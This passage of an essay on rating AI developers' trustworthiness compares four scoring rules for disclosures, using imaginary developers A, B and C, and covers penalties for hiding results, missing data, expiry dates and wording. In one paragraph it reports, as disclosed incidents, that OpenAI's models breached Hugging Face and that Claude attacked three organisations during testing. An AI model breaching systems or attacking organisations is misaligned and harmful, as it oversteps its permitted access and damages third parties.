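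Rewarding warnings also gives the rival more reason to react, because a larger b brings more advanced laboratories into the pool of those that warn. The figures above are in equilibrium if half of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced and the rival speeds up only when it thinks the chance of facing an advanced one is at least 40 per cent. Raising b by half then raises x by half, to 37.5 per cent. There are 50 per cent more warnings, but the rival speeds up 2.25 times as often.

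Points in a rating are an outside reward for disclosure. Ding finds that if a laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of accidents, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk even though rivals react. With outside rewards, they may not. A confidential channel alongside the public one can make rivals less likely to react to each public warning. The model is theoretical, and nobody knows how strongly real laboratories react, but the result is a reason to keep the points for danger warnings modest and to accept proof of a confidential warning in place of a public one. This concern doesn't apply to a poor hallucination rate, which would hardly alarm a competitor.

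Developers that disclose problems can end up looking worse than those that stay silent. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, though a Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their answers to its questions. According to a press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's AI Office sent the questions because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Any investigation would concern the breaches, not the decision to disclose them, but a developer that had kept a similar breach secret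 would have a cleaner record today.

### Four scoring rules

An example with three imaginary developers, A, B and C, shows how much the choice of scoring rule matters. The rating has 100 points: 20 for the model card, 15 for a published hallucination rate, 15 for explanations, and 50 for reliability as measured by an independent tester. A's model answers 60 per cent of the test questions correctly, B's 40 per cent and C's 80 per cent, so they earn 30, 20 and 40 points for reliability. A and B publish everything and C publishes nothing.

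| Rule | What a disclosure does for the developer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Brings full points by existing | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Entry condition | Qualifies the developer for a rating that uses only measured reliability | 60 | 40 | Not rated |
| Scaled by support | Brings points in proportion to the quality of the evidence | 66 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Uncertainty only | Narrows the range around measured reliability | 50–70 | 20–60 | 55–100 |

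Availability scoring puts B 30 points ahead of C, although B's model is right half as often. Three documents earn as many points as a perfect test result, and a developer could write all three in a week without improving its model. The rule's one advantage is that two raters will rarely disagree about whether a document exists. It is a reasonable way to measure openness, but not trustworthiness.

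Making disclosure an entry condition for a rating avoids giving developers credit for publishing documents. This makes sense for facts without which a rating is meaningless, such as which version of the model customers get. But requiring a full model card would leave customers with no rating for C, which has the most reliable of the three models. It also does little to distinguish frontier developers in places where the law already requires a card.

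### Scaling points by support

Under this rule, the rater multiplies each disclosure's maximum by a factor: 0.25 if the developer merely asserts the claim, 0.6 if it also gives the method, and 1 if outsiders have confirmed it. These three steps condense the five-level ladder of support used for checking claims. Outsiders have confirmed A's hallucination rate, and A gives the method behind its card and explanations. B only asserts its claims. The totals are

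A: (20 × 0.6) + (15 × 1) + (15 × 0.6) + 30 = 66

B: (50 × 0.25) + 20 = 32.5

C: 0 + 40 = 40

So B and C change places. The factors are illustrative, and no study has established that a described method is worth 0.6 of a confirmed result. A rater could record how often claims of each kind hold up when outsiders test them, and gradually replace the factors with figures based on those records.

Until then, the rater should check how much the factors can change before the ranking changes. B overtakes C if the factor for bare assertion is above 0.4. A stays ahead of C even if the factor for a described method falls to zero, because A's confirmed rate and measured reliability alone add up to 45 points.

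The order is more sensitive to the weights. If documents carried 20 points, divided in the same proportions, and reliability carried 80, C would lead A by 64 to 62.4. A overtakes C when documents carry more than about 22 points. Under availability scoring with the same 20/80 weights, A would still lead C by 68 to 64. A therefore comes first in the original version because documents get half of the points, a weighting that a customer who cares only about right answers has no reason to accept.

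Another weakness of scaling by support is that the factor depends on how good the evidence is, not on what it shows. A would get all 15 points for a confirmed hallucination rate, however high the rate was. The rater can correct this by giving some of the 15 points for publishing a rate that readers can interpret and the rest for how low the rate is.

The word "confirmed" also needs a strict definition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the safety policies of 12 developers and gave all of them zero on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. If a developer commissions five separate tests, each with a 20 per cent chance of being wrongly favourable, it has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one flattering report, which it could publish while suppressing the others. Terms have since improved in some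 cases, such as METR's agreement with Anthropic. A rater should give the full factor only where the tester could have published an unfavourable result, and otherwise treat the report as a described method.

### Using disclosure only to narrow the uncertainty

The last rule keeps documents out of the score. The rater starts with the independent test result and puts a range around it. With 400 questions, chance alone creates a margin of four or five points. The rater then adds an allowance for what the documents leave unknown, such as whether customers get the version that was tested and whether the test resembles their work. In the example, the total margin is 10 points for A, 20 for B and 25 for C. These margins are judgements too, but readers can see their effect.

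A cautious reader compares the lower ends of the ranges, which are 55 for C, 50 for A and 20 for B. C keeps its lead unless its uncertainty margin exceeds 30 points. The ranges describe the situation better than any single score. C's model is probably the most reliable, but C's secrecy makes that less certain, and a customer who needs to avoid a bad surprise might still choose A.

This rule is the best of the four for rating a model, because a developer can't raise the middle of the range by writing more. But it can't be used until somebody outside the company has run a test, and the developer earns no credit for its conduct. Scaling by support works better for rating the developer, because the quality of its disclosures is part of what is being rated.

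### The candour test

Whichever rule the rater chooses, publishing a bad result must lower a developer's rating less than hiding it would. Otherwise the rating gives companies a reason to withhold bad results.

Suppose a rater deducts five points for a bad published result, two for a gap, and ten if outsiders reveal that the developer hid the result. If the chance of discovery is d, hiding costs on average

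2 × (1 − d) + 10 × d

The expected deduction for hiding the result exceeds the five points for publishing it only when d, the chance of discovery, is above 37.5 per cent. Outsiders rarely find out about internal tests, so under this rating most developers would do better to hide the result. The simplest remedy is to deduct six points for the gap in disclosure, so that hiding loses more points than publishing even if nobody finds out.

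Availability scoring passes the candour test, but only because good and bad results earn the same points. A rating that multiplies the maximum by the quality of the result separates good from bad but fails the test. The worst possible result earns zero, the same as silence, and the bad publicity makes silence more attractive. Reserving five of the 15 points for publishing an interpretable rate solves this. A described method multiplies the points by 0.6, so the worst result earns three points, the best earns nine and silence earns none. A bad result still scores lower than a good one with the same support.

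A disclosure that narrows the uncertainty about a model can raise or lower trust in it, depending on how people read the range. Suppose a rater estimates a model's reliability at 60, give or take 25. The developer then publishes a poor result from a sound test, and the estimate becomes 50, give or take 10. The lower end has risen from 35 to 40, so a cautious reader thinks better of the model, but a reader who looks only at the middle thinks worse of it. The rating should therefore show the lower end at least as prominently as the middle.

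Heavier penalties for hiding information don't always produce more disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, models a seller who must pay damages to buyers if caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught increases, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller is silent. Readers of a rating get no compensation when a developer loses points, so this effect shouldn't arise, but a rater should still check whether developers respond to a penalty as intended.

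A trust rating should score each incident separately for the developer's control of its models and for its openness. The breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents count against the companies' control, and reporting them counts in favour of their openness. If another developer was found to have hidden a similar breach, it should lose points on both scores. Simply counting known incidents would favour the developers that were best at hiding them.

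Developers can also exploit the test by admitting to trivial faults. Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a standard from financial reporting, under which information is material if omitting it could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. An admission that the model sometimes uses too many bullet points doesn't meet this standard, but Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 gives more wrong answers than its predecessor does, because it might lead a customer to keep the older model.

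### Missing data

C's score depends heavily on how the rater treats missing documents. If they count as zero, C gets 40 points. If the rater gives C the average of what A and B earned for their documents under the support rule, it gets about 64. If the rater leaves out the empty criteria and rescales the rest to 100, C gets 80 and moves into first place. With rescaling, however, a developer could raise its score by withdrawing its weakest document. Filling gaps with the average also gives every developer with below-average results a reason to withhold them.

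Counting every gap as zero is too crude, however, because gaps have different causes.

| Cause of the gap | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The developer probably has the figure and could publish it cheaply | No points, and assume a poor result |
| The developer redacted the figure and explained why | No points, a wider range, and no assumption about the result |
| Only a regulator has the document | No points for public support, with a note that the regulator has it |
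| A small developer probably never ran the test | No points, with a note that the result is unknown |
| The criterion can't apply to this kind of product | Leave it out for every product of that kind and rescale |
| No outsider has tested the model | "Not yet measured", without substituting the developer's own figure |
| The rater hasn't found the document | Follow the links and ask the developer before scoring |

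If one gap could change the ranking, the rater can publish the lowest and highest totals possible given that gap. Under the support rule, C's total could be anywhere from 40 to 90 points. It would reach 90 if C published everything and outsiders confirmed it all. Publishing this range beside A's 66 shows readers that C could rank above or below A.

### Averages and separate scores

An average can hide a low grade in the one area a customer cares about. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's overall C+ combines a B+ for information sharing and a B for governance with a D+ for existential safety.

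Suppose a model scores 90 on three criteria and 10 on a fourth. The ordinary average is 70. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is 52. This penalizes the failure more, but a reader still can't distinguish the model from one that scores 52 on everything. It is better to set a minimum for each criterion that matters for the stated purpose, and to print the lowest score next to the total. A hospital might require a minimum score for unsupported claims in summaries, and good documentation should not make up for missing it.

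The developer and the model should also have separate scores. Under the support rule, developer A in the example earns 36 of the 50 points available for documents, B earns 12.5 and C earns none, so the developer scores are 72, 25 and 0 per cent. The models' measured reliability is 60, 40 and 80 per cent. The combined totals of 66, 32.5 and 40 don't show that C is a very secretive company with an accurate model. A customer who sees both scores can decide which matters more. One who can check every answer might choose C, while one who will build a service on the model for years might prefer A, because its published documents make later changes easier to follow.

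A developer score covers conduct across all the company's products, so one good model card shouldn't raise it much. Explanations should be assessed with the model, and their grade on the explanation scale should appear beside the test results.

### Expiry dates

Mamirov and colleagues observe that developers often fail to update documentation when they change a model. Ratings also go out of date when models change. Evidence collection for the 2026 AI Safety Index ended on 3 June, six days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Version 5.1 followed about 12 weeks later, and version 5.2 about 10 weeks after that. An annual rating of "Claude" would have been out of date for most of the year.

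A model score should therefore expire when the developer releases a new version or changes the default settings, the safeguards or the fallback model. It also needs a fixed expiry date, perhaps three months after the test, because developers don't announce every change. For a developer like C, which publishes no change log, one month would be safer. A rater who can't retest in time can widen the score's range as the evidence ages. Lowering the score would be a mistake, since old evidence doesn't show that the model has become worse.

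A developer score can last longer, perhaps a year, with an early review after a serious incident, a change of control or a change in the safety framework. According to eWeek, the index's reviewers found that four of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped promises to stop development unilaterally if they approached certain levels of risk. A rating based on the old commitments would still have given the companies credit for promises they no longer made. Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend that companies publish on a regular, predictable schedule so that information is available when people make decisions, and the same advice suits raters.

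### Wording the result

The published result should specify the product, the task, the date, the measured score and its range, and the main gaps. For C, it could read:

> This rating covers C's model at its default settings, answering short factual questions in English without web search. An independent tester found 80 per cent of 400 answers correct in November 2026. Reliability in similar use is probably between 55 and 100 per cent, allowing for what C has not disclosed. C has published no model card, hallucination rate or account of how the model reaches its answers. The rating expires on 31 December 2026 or when C changes the model.

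Words such as "trusted", "safe" and "certified" leave out the purpose and suggest a guarantee that the rater can't give. eWeek similarly notes that the AI Safety Index's grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. "Verified" should appear only next to the claim that somebody verified. If outsiders have confirmed A's hallucination rate but not its safety tests, the rating should read "A's hallucination rate: independently confirmed", because "A: independently verified" would suggest that they had confirmed the safety tests too.

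Decimals also suggest more precision than the method has, because half of the inputs to a score such as 32.5 are the rater's own weights and factors. Rounding to the nearest five points would give 65 for A, 35 for B and 40 for C. This would better convey how uncertain the small gap between B and C is, since it disappears if the factor for an unsupported claim rises from 0.25 to 0.4.
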